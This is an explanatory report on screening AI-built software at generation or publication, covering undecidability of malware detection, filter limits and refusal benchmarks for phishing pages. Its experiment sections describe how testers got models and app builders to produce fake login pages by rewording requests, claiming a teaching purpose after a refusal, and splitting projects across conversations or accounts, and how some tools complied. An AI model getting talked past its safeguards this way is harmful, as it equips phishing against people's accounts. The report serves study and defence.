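# Checking AI-built software when it is generated or when it is published

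## How AI-built software reaches users and where it can be stopped

AI-built software is software for which a large language model wrote all or most of the code from a person's description of what it should do. It may be a website, phone app, browser extension or desktop program. Most people who make it mean no harm, but some want to steal passwords or money, and others unknowingly release apps with security holes.

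Someone other than the maker can step in when software is generated or when it is published. AI companies run generation checks, meaning any refusal, filter, restriction or account review that applies when a person asks a model to write software. Stores and web hosts run publication checks, meaning any review or scan before a store lists the software or a host puts it online. AI app builders such as Lovable and Replit write an app from a plain-language request and usually host it too, so they can run both kinds of check.

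### From request to running product

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for building software by describing it to an AI and reading little or none of the code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 academic and practitioner sources and describes the practice as a loop. A person says what they want, the model generates code, the person runs it, and what they observe, such as an error message, goes into the next request. In the strict form of vibe coding, people accept or reject the code mainly by how it behaves, so the process loses the reader who would once have been the first to spot a problem.

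When the user is satisfied with the project, its code must be built into a package that a machine can run for visitors. According to Replit's *Publish your app*, after the user presses the button, Replit reserves cloud resources, runs security checks, builds and bundles the app, and makes that package the live version. On Lovable, publishing takes two clicks and puts a copy of the project at a public web address.

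The live copy then stays as it is until the owner publishes again. However, when a Lovable user accepts a draft of further changes, any changes to the database structure, file storage settings and server functions take effect in the live app immediately. Finally, the owner can take the app offline, or the host or store can do so in a takedown.

Most software on this path is websites. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source projects written almost entirely by two AI tools, Claude Code and Lovable. About 96% were web applications, and games came second at 1%. The median project had 8,254 lines of code and took just over eight days from first to last change. Only 11% contained a working link to a live version, so most may never have gone through a publication check. The sample excludes private code, and presumably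 most malicious code with it. Deng and colleagues also cite Lovable's own report of more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

### Four routes, unevenly guarded

App stores do the most checking before release. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app in the App Store, and Apple also scans each one for malware. Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes on Google Play, its Android store, and keeps checking it afterwards. Google also reviews updates, which for some apps can take seven days or, in exceptional cases, longer.

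Browser extensions are small programs that run inside a browser and can often read the pages a user visits. According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, every submission goes through the same review system, which is partly manual and partly automated and usually takes a few days but sometimes a few weeks. Google's *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews* explains that each new item is reviewed automatically, while regular manual reviews are for items that pose a higher risk. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, runs automated validation before it signs an extension, and a person may review the code at any time after that, according to its *Signing and distributing your add-on*. Ordinary versions of Firefox refuse unsigned extensions, so these checks also apply to extensions that developers distribute from their own sites.

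The web has no single checkpoint that all software must pass before publication. Apple tells developers who dislike its rules that "there is always the open Internet". AI app builders can scan a site before hosting it, as Lovable and Replit do. But Lovable's security findings do not block publication by default, and on Replit a setting determines whether a critical finding blocks the release or is only recorded.

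Direct download falls somewhere in between. For Macs, Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* describes an automated malware scan that usually takes less than an hour and "is not App Review". If the software later turns out to be malicious, Apple can revoke its approval and block the app, as Apple's *Notarization* explains. On Android, where people can install apps from outside the official store (sideloading), Google's Play Protect scanner runs on the phone and checks apps from any source.

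The thorough reviews apply to phone apps, but AI-built software consists overwhelmingly of web apps, according to figures from Deng and colleagues. Web apps can go live after a scan of a few seconds or with no scan at all.

### What each check has to go on

A check at generation can use the request, the rest of the conversation, whatever the company knows about the account and, once the model has written it, the code. The model may refuse the request. A separate filter may also screen it first, as in Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, where a second model sorts each prompt into categories such as hate or criminal planning so that the operator can block it before the main model receives it. The check cannot use information about what happens later, including the address where the page will appear, the people who will receive a link to it,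 and the changes someone makes by hand.

Reviewers who check software at publication have the finished product, the publisher's account and the publisher's description. Google looks more closely at new developers, new extensions, dangerous permission requests and significant code changes. Apple asks for a working demo account, live servers during review and an explanation of any feature that is not obvious, and it forbids hidden or dormant features. The ban on hidden features depends partly on the developer's honesty, because reviewers can only examine what the app does during review. Behaviour that appears only afterwards, through an update or a signal from the developer's server, is a post-approval change.

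Reviewers usually can't see the conversation that produced the code. A request to copy a particular bank's site would make the intent clear, but a store sees only the resulting page. A company that both generates and hosts the software could check the conversation and the page together.

### A fake bank page and an open expense tracker

Two hypothetical projects show why this matters. One is a fake login page for a real bank, built to steal customers' passwords. The other is an expense tracker that a freelancer builds in good faith, but with a database that anyone on the internet can read.

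The fake page could be detected when someone requests it, if the request reveals its purpose. The request may well not do so, because login pages are among the most ordinary things people ask for, and a contractor working for the bank might want nearly the same page. According to TechRadar's *Top AI website builder Lovable hit in worrying cyberattack*, Lovable told the security firm Proofpoint that it had added real-time detection as users prompt the tool, along with daily automated scans of published projects.

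Abuse is easier to recognize at publication. A phishing page (one that tricks people into giving up passwords) may now show a bank's name at an address unrelated to the bank, perhaps under an account that is a few hours old. The security company Guardio scans new Lovable sites for phishing and describes this as catching abuse "at the point of creation". It is a publication check, though, since Lovable's head of security says in the same announcement that every site is scanned as it is published. If that scan misses a phishing page, the next one may come up to a day later. If that also misses it, the page stays up until a visitor, the bank or a researcher reports it.

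The request for the expense tracker gives the model no reason to refuse. The fault arises when the model sets up the database without row-level security, the rules that determine which user may read which row. A check on the code as the model writes it might catch this. Replit, for instance, reviews the files its AI agent changes for common insecure patterns, though it calls this a lightweight check and not a review of the whole codebase. The freelancer's own testing will not reveal the fault, because the app works correctly when they sign in and view their own expenses.

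Publication is the best chance to catch the tracker's fault, because Lovable automatically checks for database tables without per-row rules before publishing. If the project uses Lovable's built-in database, a critical finding brings up a warning with a button to fix the problem and another that reads "Publish anyway". A freelancer who does not know what row-level security is, and wants the app online today, could easily click "Publish anyway". Workspace administrators can turn on a setting that blocks publication instead, and it is on by default in new Enterprise workspaces.

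A subtler fault would probably pass the automatic scan without any warning. When Lovable (2026) introduced the scan, it said the scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and does not check an app's own code for logic flaws. A deeper scan checks for these flaws and takes two to four minutes, but Lovable does not require it before publication.

An app store review would not necessarily catch this security hole either. Apple's rules require appropriate security for user data, but a reviewer who signs in with the demo account sees the same working app that the freelancer saw. The hole is on a server and shows only when someone queries the database without going through the app.

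### Malicious, flawed and rule-breaking software

The fake bank page is malicious software because its maker intends the harm. The tracker is flawed software, since its maker means well and the harm comes from a mistake. Rule-breaking software violates the policy of a store or host, whether or not it would hurt anyone. For example, Apple rejects both apps with leftover placeholder text and prank apps that pretend to track someone's location. Malicious software nearly always breaks the rules too, so the categories overlap.

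Keeping them apart matters because they need different remedies and because operators tend to count all violations together. The useful remedy for an expense tracker is to fix its database, since refusing to build it helps nobody. *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) reports that Lovable's policy filter blocks about 1,000 projects a day. The filter applies more than a dozen company policies, and the total is not broken down, so readers cannot tell how many of the blocked projects resembled the fake bank page.

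### Four measures of a check

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that a check lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks, which is usually called over-refusal at the generation stage. Coverage is the share of all harmful software that goes through the check. Time in store is the time between a harmful item's publication, or last update, and its removal.

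Some made-up numbers show how the first three interact. Suppose criminals build 1,000 fake bank pages in a month and put 400 of them on hosts that run a certain scan, which catches 360. The miss rate is 40 out of 400, or 10%, and coverage is 40%. The share of all fake pages that the scan stops is

coverage × (1 − miss rate) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%.

The scan's vendor could truthfully advertise a 90% catch rate even though nearly two thirds of the fake pages went live. If the same hosts also receive 99,600 honest pages and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the scan blocks 996 honest pages along with the 360 fake ones. Because harmful items are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes.

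Miss rate is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody has a full list of the flaws that went undetected. Deng and colleagues estimated it for their own auditing tool, which combines AI agents with human validation. Two outside security researchers examined 20 projects without seeing the tool's reports and found nothing the tool had missed. As a rule of thumb, if a test produces no failures in n tries, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so they estimated a miss rate below 3/20, or 15%. They also ran the tool on Juice Shop, a practice web shop with a list of known flaws, and it found 95.7% of them. Both tests could understate the miss rate, because they don't count flaws that the outside researchers also overlooked or that are missing from the Juice Shop list.

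Time in store can understate exposure, because removing software from a store does not always stop people from using it. After Google takes down a Chrome extension for an ordinary violation, people who already have it can keep using it. Chrome disables the extension only if the problem remains unresolved for several weeks, and users may switch it back on. If the extension is malware, Chrome disables it on every device and users cannot re-enable it.

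### Where the evidence comes from

Theory can establish the limits of what even a perfect check could detect. For example, no filter can detect an intention that appears nowhere in its input. Theory cannot supply error rates, so researchers measure them with controlled tests. They send a model requests that they have already sorted into harmful and harmless, or run prepared samples through a scanner, and count the errors. These tests can yield both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, but only for the items and version tested. Real attacks may differ from the test items, and controlled tests do not measure coverage.

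Calculating a check's real-world miss rate requires knowing how many harmful items it blocked and how many it let through. Operators know the first number and choose whether to publish it, as Lovable did with its figure of 1,000 projects a day. Outsiders can search a store or the open web for items that got through, but the blocked items never become public. The two counts rarely cover the same period and use the same definition of harm, so good miss rates for working stores and hosts are scarce.

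Investigations of individual cases give the most detail about single failures. The real counterpart of the expense tracker is CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Deng and colleagues recount that inadequate row-level security on sites generated by Lovable let attackers reach user data without signing in. A case like this proves that a fault reached live sites, and an investigator can often work out which step failed to stop it. Finding out how common the fault is among other apps requires measurement, because people investigate the cases that went badly.

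## What each check can know in principle

Generation checks and publication checks both have to determine whether software is harmful. No automatic procedure can do this correctly for every program, but the proof of this doesn't rule out checks that are right most of the time.

### Why no scanner can be perfect

The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for every program. David Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, shows how the result carries over to harmful software. Take any program and attach a harmful action to its end. The combined program does harm only if the original finishes, so a perfect harm detector would also solve the halting problem. (The original might do harm of its own along the way, so Evans first redirects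 everything it writes to a disposable copy of the files.)

Rice's theorem generalizes this. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Examples of such properties are sending passwords to a stranger and never showing one user's expenses to another.

Fred Cohen, who pioneered the formal study of computer viruses, reached the same conclusion about them with a shorter argument. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he imagines a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector calls it harmless, so the detector is wrong either way. According to Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, in *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, the argument has a small flaw because it fails if the detector is itself a virus. Cohen later fixed this with a proof based on the halting problem.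 Selçuk and colleagues also describe a stronger result by David Chess and Steve White, that in theory there are viruses no program can detect without false alarms, even after analysts have studied a sample completely.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to filters on language models that write code. The theorem applies equally at publication, because a store's scanner checks the same code for the same properties.

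These results are weaker in practice than they sound. They assume a computer with unlimited memory, which real machines lack. Evans points out that the halting problem for a real computer could in theory be settled by running through all its possible states, but even a cheap device with 16 kilobytes of memory has more states than the universe has atoms. More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that a detector that always gives an answer will be wrong about some programs, not how many. Selçuk and colleagues describe a test of a tool that compares programs with templates of malicious behaviour. It caught all 14 variants of two email worms but missed all seven variants of a third because of a gap in the prototype. It raised no false alarms on harmless programs, though it could not analyse about 2% of them.

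A scan can determine exactly whether a database table has any row-level security rules, because that depends on the table's settings, not on the app's behaviour. The theorem does apply to whether the rules and the app's code together keep every user out of everyone else's data, because that depends on behaviour. This is one reason why Lovable's quick scan can find a missing rule but not a logic flaw.

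### The same code for a tester and a thief

Even knowing everything a program does would often not be enough to tell whether it is harmful. Companies hire security testers to try to break into their systems, and a tester may use the same password-guessing program as a thief. The tester has the owner's permission, but that permission appears nowhere in the code. Programs like this are usually called dual-use. Evans gives the milder example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which may be malware or an ad blocker that the machine's owner chose to install.

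Suppose a thief and a tester submit identical programs with identical descriptions. A check has to block both at the same rate. If it blocks every such program, it misses no thieves but stops every tester. If it blocks 30% of them at random, its miss rate is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 30%. Under any rule, the two rates add up to 100% for these programs. Faster computers and better models can't lower that total, because the check lacks the information needed to tell the thief from the tester.

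Asking the user about the purpose isn't enough to establish it, since a thief can invent one. Waiting until publication helps less with a password guesser than with the fake bank page, since a store doesn't learn whose login page a buyer will use it on.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful project

A person can also hide a harmful purpose by splitting the work into separate requests. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its components each have ordinary uses, so someone who knows how to combine them can request them one at a time. A filter that checks each request in isolation then finds nothing harmful.

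The same thing happens outside software. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who sought remote jobs under false identities and asked AI models only for things like cover letters and answers to interview questions. The paper argues that detection requires examining many conversations together.

That works only if the company can tell which conversations belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who spread a project over accounts that the company cannot connect. The attack can pass if the company checks each account separately, but pooling the accounts can make unrelated honest requests look like parts of an attack. If honest users ask for familiar combinations and attackers ask for new ones, the company can detect the attackers by looking for new combinations, with few false alarms. When honest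 users also bring new combinations, stronger protection necessarily means more false alarms. AI app builders are probably closer to the second situation, because people use them for many different one-off projects.

The pieces can be ordinary. The 91 tasks in the paper's dataset break down into 365 pieces of functionality, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces, about 31 for each.

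A company also cannot simply give its monitor a list of harmful projects to watch for, because nobody can know the full set of harmful intentions in advance (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026).

A publication check has an advantage here because it usually receives the assembled program. It loses that advantage if the maker never publishes the program or holds back a piece until the review is over.

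### Between review and use

Any check examines software at one moment, and people use it later. Malware often contains behaviour that stays dormant until a certain date, a system event or a network command. Selçuk and colleagues explain that finding every such trigger is also undecidable. Still, the research tool MineSweeper found the trigger and the hidden behaviour in every real malware sample its makers tried, in 2 to 28 minutes each. Dormant code is at least present in the package, so a patient reviewer has a chance of finding it.

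Code or content that the developer's server sends after approval is harder to check, because even a perfect analysis of the package covers only what the package contains. Reviewers may notice that an app can load new material, but that ability does not distinguish it from an ordinary news app. Stores miss post-approval changes even when they keep checking apps after release.

A generation check comes even earlier, so more can change after it. Later changes can make well-meant software unsafe too. Lovable applies database changes to the live app without republishing it, so the freelancer's expense tracker could pass the scan and gain an unprotected table the next day.

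### The limits of filters around a model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves limits on filters for both prompts and answers, assuming that certain cryptographic puzzles take a long time to solve. For some models, a prompt filter cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. In some settings, no efficient output filter can recognize harmful answers, even with more computing time than the model.

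These are proofs that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived before someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves stole more than $60 million. The result on prompts also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model and cannot see its inner workings. A developer could avoid those conditions by using a filter as capable as the model, but computing would cost roughly twice as much, and the developer would then need to establish that the filter was trustworthy.

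Glukhov and colleagues prove a related limit for filters that judge answers by their meaning. If a model can disguise its answers so that only the user can decode them, a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing. Software partly avoids this limit because a computer must eventually be able to run the code, so a host that monitors running programs can catch behaviour that was unreadable as text.

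### Ten million submissions

Since errors are unavoidable, their number matters. Suppose a large platform receives 10 million submissions, of which 1% are malicious, and its check misses 5% of the malicious ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic.

There are 100,000 malicious submissions, so the check misses 5,000 and blocks 95,000. Of the 9.9 million harmless submissions, it blocks 198,000. The share of blocked items that are truly malicious is

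95,000 ÷ (95,000 + 198,000) ≈ 32%.

The check catches 95% of malicious submissions, but only 32% of the submissions it blocks are malicious, so about two in three blocked makers have done nothing wrong. Halving the miss rate would raise that 32% only to 33%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 83%. If only 0.1% of all submissions were malicious, it would fall below 5% at the original error rates.

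A platform could have people look at everything the scanner flags. At ten minutes each, 293,000 items would take almost 49,000 hours, or about 27 people working full time for a year. A large store can afford that, but a small host that offers free websites would struggle to.

### Two checks in a row

Running both checks seems better than running one. If the generation check misses 40% of harmful projects, the publication check misses 10%, and their failures are independent, then 4% (0.4 × 0.1) get past both.

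Independence is a generous assumption, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose a skilled fifth of them get past the generation check 90% of the time and the publication check 40% of the time. For everyone else the rates are 27.5% and 2.5%. Averaged over all attackers, the miss rates are still 40% and 10%, but the share that gets past both is now

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.275 × 0.025 = 7.75%.

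That is nearly double the first answer, and the skilled fifth of attackers account for 93% of it. The first check removes mostly clumsy attackers, so those who reach the second are more skilled on average, and it misses 19% of them instead of 10%. An operator that tested its scanner on a general sample of malware would overestimate how well it performs behind another check.

The publication check might also be strongest where the generation check was weakest, if it used evidence that the generation check lacked, such as the web address. Fewer than 4% would then get through. A second check is therefore more useful if it uses new information than if it analyzes the same code again. But it also adds false alarms. If two checks each blocked 2% of honest projects and their errors were independent, together they would block almost 4%.

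So far every harmful project has met both checks. In reality some people use open-weight models, which they can run without the developer's controls, and some publish where nobody scans. Let c1 and c2 be the coverage of the generation and publication checks, and m1 and m2 their miss rates. If all of these are independent, the share of harmful software that gets through is

[1 − c1(1 − m1)] × [1 − c2(1 − m2)].

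With coverage of 50% and 60% and the same miss rates as before, this is 0.70 × 0.46, or about 32%, which is eight times the figure with full coverage.

| Change to the example | Harmful software that gets through |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Publication check never misses | 28% |
| Generation check never misses | 23% |
| Generation coverage rises to 90% | 21% |
| Neither check ever misses | 20% |
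| Publication coverage rises to 90% | 13% |

In this example, extending the publication check to more hosts helps more than making both checks perfect where they already operate. The calculation probably still underestimates how much gets through, because a person who avoids one check is likely to avoid the other. If everyone who published outside the publication check's reach had also avoided the generation check, about 43% would get through.

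### Where the defence belongs

Researchers disagree about whether most of the effort should go into checks at generation or at publication. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for defences outside the model. Their main example is the phishing email, which reads like any other urgent message from work. The malicious part is the page or attachment that the email asks the reader to open, and the model never receives it. Making a model refuse to write phishing emails would therefore mean making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely instead on defences where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

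They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also think it is much easier to judge an account afterwards than a single request, since an analyst may have hundreds of requests to consider and perhaps evidence of an actual attack. Account review is a generation check, so their position leaves a useful role for AI companies.

The email example only partly applies to AI app builders, because someone who asks for a fake bank page is asking for the malicious object itself. The model still can't tell a thief from the bank's contractor, but few honest people need a copy of a bank's login page, so refusing does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about nude images, calling a blanket refusal a worthwhile tradeoff even though a model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. The argument for moving defences downstream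 is therefore strongest for software with many honest uses.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements for either side are unhelpful. One good reason to keep some in the model is that much harmful software never goes through a publication check. A thief can run a password guesser at home without a store or a host, so the model's refusal may be the last chance to stop the program before it does damage. A refusal also comes before anyone has typed a password into a fake login page, while a takedown often comes after someone already has.

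Ball and colleagues go further and argue that judgement about harm has to be part of the model, because filters outside it cannot do the job. But even a model with the judgement of an experienced security consultant would lack some facts, such as whether the bank had hired the person asking, although it could request proof. Their theorem also doesn't rule out the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, because it concerns a filter that has only the prompt and the answer. A host can also use the address, complaints from visitors and the behaviour of the running site.

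Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader case for downstream defences in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment (making models behave as intended) is only one, and they say that resilience, "the most neglected component today", must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, checks at generation will still not cover all AI-built software, however well the leading companies' models refuse harmful requests. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that the downstream approach places a great burden on the rest of society, which has to scan, verify and adapt.

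An older legal idea helps to decide between checking software when it is generated and checking it when it is published. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should hold third parties responsible for misconduct they could have prevented. It defines gatekeepers as private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For this to work, the wrongdoer must need that cooperation, and the gatekeeper must be able to recognize the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

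An app store meets the first requirement on a phone that accepts apps from nowhere else. A web host doesn't meet it, because the owner of a rejected page can try another host. An AI company also fails it whenever an open-weight model can write the same program, as one certainly can for a login page. A company that both generates and hosts software is best placed to meet the second requirement, but its customers can still go elsewhere.

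The ability to block misconduct does not by itself justify a legal duty to block it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that holding gatekeepers liable makes sense only where, combined with penalties for the wrongdoers, it deters misconduct at a lower cost than the alternatives. That comparison would have to include the 198,000 projects that, on the assumed figures above, would be blocked although their makers had done nothing wrong. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, adds that legal scholars had mostly studied one gatekeeper at a time, although several interdependent ones act on the same business deal. AI-built software also has interdependent gatekeepers. A host that trusts AI companies to refuse the worst requests may scan less carefully, which makes it more likely to miss harmful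 software that those companies failed to stop.

For well-meant software, the choice between checking at generation and checking at publication is much less contentious. The freelancer with the expense tracker isn't trying to evade anyone and would welcome a working fix. The database is easiest to protect when the model sets it up, and a scan at publication adds a second check with little effort. Here the risk that both checks fail together comes from the tools, since a model that writes the code and later reviews it may overlook the same mistake twice.

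## Experiments on whether AI refuses to build harmful software

Controlled tests of generation checks, called refusal tests, need a set of harmful requests, several models and a rule for deciding which answers count as refusals. The requests and the rule can affect the measured miss rate as much as the model does, so results from different tests are hard to compare.

### Why refusal rates cannot be pooled

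*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public sets of requests for malicious code, ranging in size from 100 to 12,662 requests. Some sets contain open requests for malware, while others contain requests that are disguised or that mention no harmful purpose.

Reported refusal rates range from nearly 100% to less than 1%. AdvBench, from 2023, contains short, blunt requests, and the leading models of the time refused almost all of them. CIRCLE, from 2025, consists of requests to run code that would use up a computer's memory, processor time or disk space, and GPT-4.1 refused only 0.5% of those. The two sets ask for very different things, so the gap doesn't mean that safeguards got much worse in two years.

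Even within one set of requests, the overall refusal rate depends on the mix of request types. RMCBench (2024), the first set designed specifically to test resistance to requests for malicious code, reported that 11 models refused 28.71% of its 473 requests. The models refused 40.36% of requests that described a program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied existing code to work from. These figures imply that about 60% of the requests were in words. If the proportions were reversed, the overall refusal rate would have been about 23%. Newer models have since replaced the 11 tested, so the 28.71% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

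Models also respond differently to requests for explanations and requests for programs. Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, which refused nearly all requests to explain something harmful but fewer of the matching requests for working code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models. A test set with many requests for explanations will therefore overstate how often a model refuses to write harmful software.

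The remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as a refusal. A model might decline in one sentence and supply the code in the next, or it might supply code that does nothing. Some researchers read the answers themselves, some run the code, and many ask another language model to judge. When several judges label the same answers, a statistic called Fleiss' kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

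kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose judges label 90% of answers as refusals, and any two of them agree on 91% of answers. Two judges labelling at random in those proportions would still agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

None of the thirteen sets came with a statistic of this kind for its refusal labels, but MalwareBench did compare its judge with people. Three experts labelled 300 answers, and the judging model, GPT-4o, matched their labels about 80% of the time. Two other candidate judges matched them less than 70% of the time. Models rejected 60.93% of MalwareBench's plain requests but only 39.92% of its disguised ones. Judging error alone is unlikely to explain this 21-point drop, but the drop's exact size is uncertain because the judge differed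 from people on about a fifth of the answers.

Young and Moody therefore did not calculate an overall refusal rate. Each test is more useful for comparing models or ways of asking under that test's conditions.

### Fake login pages that have to work

Many refusal tests never check whether the resulting software works. In *PhishGen* (October 2026), Ji, Kim and colleagues asked 14 models to imitate the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and Wells Fargo, then ran what the models produced. Four of the models were "uncensored", meaning open models that had been altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests. The researchers supplied different combinations of descriptions, screenshots and page code, and reworded requests in twelve ways, partly to get around safeguards. Most requests did not mention phishing.

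A page counted as working only if test software could enter made-up login details, submit them and find them saved afterwards. The researchers didn't repair any code by hand, because they wanted to simulate an attacker with little programming experience.

The models answered 96.8% of 30,192 requests, and 96.2% of the answers displayed as a web page. Of those 28,121 pages, 10,889 (38.7%) worked from end to end. In the most common failure, the page seemed to accept the login details but never saved them.

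| Source of pages | Requests answered | Displayed pages that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 95% | 90% |
| Llama 4 | 99.9% | 79% |
| Gemini | 99% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 | 99% | 50% |
| GPT 5 | 81% | 34% |
| Daredevil (uncensored) | 100% | 29% |
| 64 real phishing kits | n/a | 58% |

The models' skill affected their success rates more than their willingness to comply. Uncensored models answered almost every request, but their success rates rarely passed 45.4%, even when the request openly mentioned phishing. GPT 4.1 succeeded 86.3% to 94.1% of the time, depending on the brand. However, all the uncensored models were small, so the experiment did not test how a large one would perform. Anyone can download Llama 4, which Ji and colleagues class as commercial, and 79% of its pages worked.

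Counting refusals alone can mislead. GPT 5 refused about 19% of requests, which gives it a miss rate of 81%, but only 27% of requests led to a working page. It refused most often for PayPal and Wells Fargo. Many of its other answers were generic login pages, and most of its pages did not name the brand they were supposed to imitate. The brand's name appeared on about 3% of its PayPal and Wells Fargo pages. Some of its code sent visitors to the real site without capturing anything, which Ji and colleagues cautiously interpret as possibly protective.

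The researchers compared these pages with phishing kits, the ready-made bundles that criminals use. They found 64 kits for the same four brands in a collection gathered between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 37 (57.8%) worked, which is better than the models' average but worse than the best three models. The comparison is a little unfair to the kits because the total includes 13 that could not be tested, as their makers had left a placeholder where the address for stolen data should go. Among the other 51, about 73% worked, slightly above Gemini's rate.

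The kits also looked more convincing than the generated pages. A recognizable logo appeared on 42.2% of the kits but only 18.2% of the generated pages. When 61 people compared generated pages with the originals, they rated the similarity 2.02 out of 5 on average.

A phishing page that imitates a brand poorly can be harder to catch with a check at publication. Phishpedia, a detector that looks for known logos in screenshots, flagged 53.1% of the phishing kits but only 15.5% of the AI-generated pages. Some of the pages it missed were probably too generic to fool many people. Still, a host that checked only for logos would miss most AI-built phishing pages, including some that work.

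Ji and colleagues did not test hosting, registering a web address or avoiding takedown, so 38.7% is not the share of attempts that would reach a victim. When the results came out, OpenAI had already released successors to the GPT 4.1 and GPT 5 models used in the experiment.

### Coding agents and app builders

Coding agents can answer questions, but they also create files and run commands. Young and Moody report that the paper on JAWS-Bench, one of the thirteen request sets, found attacks about 1.6 times as likely to succeed when a model worked as an agent.

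*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) reports a February test of 40 coding agents. Spear-phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person or group. Each agent received five versions of a request to copy one real website, along with a screenshot and a claim that the copy was for teaching. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the site ran without repairs, but they did not test whether it could steal a password.

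Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex produced a running site all five times. Claude Opus 4.5 and the five Llama models all had a success rate of 0%, but Opus 4.5 refused, while the Llama models mostly described how to write the code and failed to build a site that ran.

The paper's methods section says that no model refused, but its results section says that Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium-3 did. The results section is more believable because both agents stopped after producing very little text and neither built a site.

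Llama 4's scores also differ greatly from those in PhishGen, where most of the pages it produced worked. This is probably because Ji and colleagues asked only for code, while Malloy and Tegawende's agents also had to operate a programming environment. A model's ability to produce working harmful software can depend on the setup, even when its safeguards stay the same.

Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) is an older test that included an AI app builder, Lovable. In April 2025, researchers followed a script in which a beginner creates a text-message scam that leads to a fake Microsoft login page. They awarded up to 380 points for useful help and converted the total to a scale on which 10 is the most resistant to abuse. ChatGPT scored 8.0, Claude 4.3 and Lovable 1.8, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database.

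ChatGPT and Claude both refused the opening request, then supplied code when the tester claimed an ethical purpose. ChatGPT resisted most of the later requests, while Claude helped with many of them. Lovable built the fake page immediately and put it online at an address resembling Microsoft's name. It at first declined to store stolen passwords, but complied when the tester asked again later in the script.

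These scores reflect both how willing a tool is to help and how much it is able to do. Lovable, for example, received 19 of the 20 points for help with hosting, largely because it automatically hosts whatever it builds. Automatic hosting is a real risk, but a chatbot without hosting could not have earned those points, however willing it was to help.

Guardio's results also warrant caution because the company tested only one scenario and sells protection against scams, which it advertises in the same article. The companies have since replaced the models Guardio tested, and Lovable has added safeguards. Guardio planned to extend the test but does not appear to have done so. Another security company, Netcraft, has since described internal tests that produced fake login pages with working password capture, but it gave no scores.

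### Harmful work spread over several requests

Isak and Dressman (2026) report newer figures on phishing in *Magnet*, published in August. They gave nine models two harmful projects, a phishing page with an email leading to it and an improvised incendiary weapon. They delivered each project in a single request, as a series of requests in one conversation, or split across separate conversations that shared only the necessary results. A run succeeded if it produced enough of the project to score at least 50% on a checklist.

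The average success rate was 18.7% when the work was requested all at once, 26% when it was split up within one conversation and 37.4% when it was split across separate conversations. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the work was split, which suggests that splitting helped avoid safeguards. But it did little to help with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages include the weapon project, which involved no software.

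On the phishing project, GPT-5 mini produced a login page in 82% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 30% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced none in 60 runs, so its true rate on this script is probably below 5%, by the 3/n rule of thumb. The runs without a login page can't all be counted as refusals, because some may have failed at an earlier step.

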